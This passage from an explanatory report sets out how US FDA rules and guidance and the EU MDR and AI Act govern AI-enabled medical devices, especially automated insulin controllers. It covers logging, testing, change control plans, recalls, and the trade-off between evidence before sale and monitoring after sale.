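The controller has to record its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, and the pump has to record all the insulin it delivers. However, FDA's minimum list for the controller does not include glucose readings, which are needed to identify the third fault. The IEC standard on closed-loop control does require a log of measured values.

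Clearance does not guarantee that the parts will keep working together. The two recalls involving the Dexcom G7, a separately made sensor, were for faults in the pump software. A change by any of the three companies can create a new fault, so they need to tell one another about updates as well as injuries.

None of the three rules mentions machine learning or training data. A learned controller would have to meet the same requirements as a hand-designed one, but the rules do not require anyone to check whether its training data included people like the user.

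### FDA's draft advice on AI-enabled devices

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses that gap by recommending what manufacturers should submit when a device contains an AI model. Even the final version will not be legally binding. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on October 1, 2026, FDA listed the draft among the documents it aims to finalize in fiscal 2027. No final version appears to have been published yet.

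The draft advises manufacturers to keep the test data away from the developers and generally to collect it at different sites from the training data. It says three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers may remove wrong or incomplete values from the training data, but should process the test data only in ways that match real use. By this standard, manufacturers should not test a glucose forecaster only on recordings with the sudden jumps removed, unless the device itself would reject them.

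Manufacturers should also report results for subgroups, for example by age, sex, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. A subgroup does not have to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it, so its results can be imprecise. If a model is right for 18 of 20 patients in a subgroup, its observed accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

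FDA recommends that a submission describe any quality checks on the input data, and that the label explain how losing an input could affect performance. Where the risk justifies it, manufacturers should test the model against reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. A stuck sensor is foreseeable, so a manufacturer of a learned insulin controller would struggle to justify not testing for one.

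The main recommendation for rare events is to disclose gaps in the training data. If the data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the label could include that fact. A doctor would then know to look for other evidence when the model suggests that diagnosis. The same disclosure would be less useful to the wearer of an automatic pump, because the wearer does not review each dose.

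The draft also recommends monitoring after release, because testing before sale may not completely control the risks. The monitoring plan should cover changes in patients, disease prevalence and device use, as well as damaged or missing data. It should also explain how the manufacturer will correct a decline in performance.

A company seeking 510(k) clearance generally doesn't have to submit a monitoring plan to FDA unless the special controls for its type of device require one. FDA can make monitoring a special control when it classifies a new type of device, or a condition of approval for a class III device. Submitting a plan is therefore voluntary for many AI-enabled devices, though manufacturers must still manage risks and handle complaints.

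### Approving a model's future changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a model may need a new FDA submission before releasing it. A predetermined change control plan removes the need for a new submission for changes that FDA has reviewed in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final, nonbinding guidance on these plans.

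Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan:

- a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including acceptance criteria;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

In one of the guidance's examples, a plan could cover retraining a patient-monitoring model to reduce false alarms, but not adding a new predictive claim. Suppose the plan requires the retrained model to detect at least 90% of real emergencies. If a new version detects 92% and cuts false alarms from ten a day to six, the company can release it to hospitals without a new submission. The company cannot use the plan to release a version that detects only 88%, even if it cuts false alarms to four a day. Adding the ability to predict emergencies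 hours ahead would require a new submission, however well it worked.

A plan can cover automatic updates and updates for a single hospital or patient. The protocol should include monitoring and the conditions for returning to an earlier version. If a company does not follow its authorized plan, the device may violate US law.

Plans suit slow changes better than sudden ones. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a sepsis model each year on recent patients and write the tests in advance, but it probably can't specify the right response to a disease that does not yet exist. A plan might still allow retraining during an epidemic, but only if the plan lists that change and there is enough outcome data for the model to pass the planned tests.

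Brown and Szewczyk also explain that if a company compares its new device with an older one that has a change plan, it must use the older device as it was before the planned changes. The company can use the updated version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version separately.

### Reports and recalls

After a device is sold, manufacturers have legal duties that do not depend on the AI guidance. They must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Under US regulations, the deadline is usually 30 calendar days after the company learns of the event, or five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

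These duties do little to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, because nobody may recognize it as a device failure.

When a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, it generally has ten working days to report this to FDA, which assigns the recall to one of three classes:

| Class | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or only a remote probability of serious harm |
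| III | Harm is unlikely |

FDA classifies recalls by the probability of harm as well as its severity, so a fault that could kill someone may be in Class II if FDA considers a death very unlikely. This may be why Tandem's unexpected-bolus recall was in Class II and its trend-fault recall in Class I, though the FDA records do not include a reason for the difference. Companies often contact users before FDA has assigned a class, so users should not wait for the class before following a company's instructions.

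### Generative AI

Devices built on generative AI can accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones, so tests designed for a fixed set of outputs do not suit them well. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices on August 18 and asked for comments. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper ranks risk by how independently the device acts and how severe the consequences of a wrong output could be. A chatbot that explains insulin would rank low on the first scale, and one that set doses without approval would rank high on both. FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on their knowledge and safety behavior and then in real or realistic clinical conditions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not commit FDA to any action.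 RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies whether or not a device contains AI. It lists closed-loop systems as an example of class III, its highest class. An independent organization called a notified body must assess a class III device before sale. FDA put AID controllers in class II, but the two systems define their classes differently and FDA's special controls are detailed, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

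The MDR requires programmable devices to be reliable and to reduce the consequences of a single fault as far as possible. For an insulin pump, losing the sensor signal would be one such fault. The manufacturer must also gather data after sale. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if the incident involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. It must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if that could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This could reveal a gradual decline in the device's performance that no single case would show, if users report the incidents.

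The EU's AI Act adds requirements for devices that contain an AI system. Its definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A neural network that sets insulin doses is clearly covered and a simple threshold rule probably isn't, but whether the definition covers a model-predictive controller with a few self-adjusting settings could be disputed. A dosing device that uses machine learning would count as "high-risk" because it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment.

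Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the device will be used, and as free of errors and complete as possible. The developer must also look for gaps and biases in the data. Removing errors can make the data less representative. For example, if a developer deletes every faulty CGM reading from the training data, the data represent daily use less well. Keeping the faulty readings and labeling them as faults would serve both requirements better.

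Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. For a learned insulin controller, these could include a dose limit enforced outside the model and a return to preset basal insulin. The article does not set a maximum dose or an acceptable error rate.

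The 2026 amendments postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices that need a notified body. The MDR applies in the meantime. The duties start earlier, on December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for selecting job applicants. Devices on the market before the 2028 date will generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

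The AI Act also has a counterpart to FDA's change plans. If a system continues to learn after sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation.

The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of these requirements would not apply to them directly. Supporters say this would avoid checking the same device under two laws. Critics object that the MDR has no equivalent to Article 10's detailed requirements for training data.

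### How much evidence should come before sale?

Regulators disagree with some manufacturers, and with one another, about how much must be known before a device reaches patients. Those who favor earlier sale argue that delay also harms people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports FDA's two risk scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Its members include device manufacturers, which would benefit from lighter requirements, but patients do lose out when useful devices are delayed. In trials, for example, automated insulin delivery gave users nearly three more hours a day in the target glucose range.

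This argument is stronger for rare faults. Suppose a fault seriously injures one user in every million patient-days. A two-year trial with 1,000 people would have only about a 52% chance of seeing it at all. With 100,000 users after sale, the fault would injure someone about every ten days. Requiring the trial first would therefore keep the device from 100,000 people for two years, with only about an even chance of detecting a fault that would have injured about 73 of them in that time.

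The calculation changes if the device is not much better than those already on sale, because its users lose little by waiting. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes and reports the injuries. If people reported only 1% of them, the manufacturer would receive a report about every 1,000 days, and the fault could injure about 100 people before the first report arrived.

FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a device runs with little human involvement, which is another argument for requiring more evidence before sale. Withdrawing a device later can also harm people who depend on it, as the injuries from pumps that stopped delivering insulin suggest. The first people injured by a fault also do not benefit from what others learn from it.

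Some faults are common enough that a trial should find them. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 patient-days would appear about 22 times in a trial the size of the main Omnipod 5 study. If 100,000 people used the device after it went on sale, the same fault would occur 100 times a day, so there is little justification for leaving users to discover it.

The argument for gathering evidence after sale also depends on manufacturers being required to gather it. FDA can require the manufacturer of an AID controller to collect data on rare adverse events after sale, but only "when determined to be necessary". The requirement for monitoring plans in 510(k) submissions is also limited, so a device could reach the market with little evidence on rare events and no specific obligation on its manufacturer to produce more.

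Manufacturers can get more evidence before sale without longer trials by simulating sensor faults, as in the safety case example. These simulations take only days to run. FDA's controller rule requires tests of lost communication and out-of-bounds data, but does not explicitly require tests with false readings that look normal. Requiring those tests too would delay a product far less than another year of trials.
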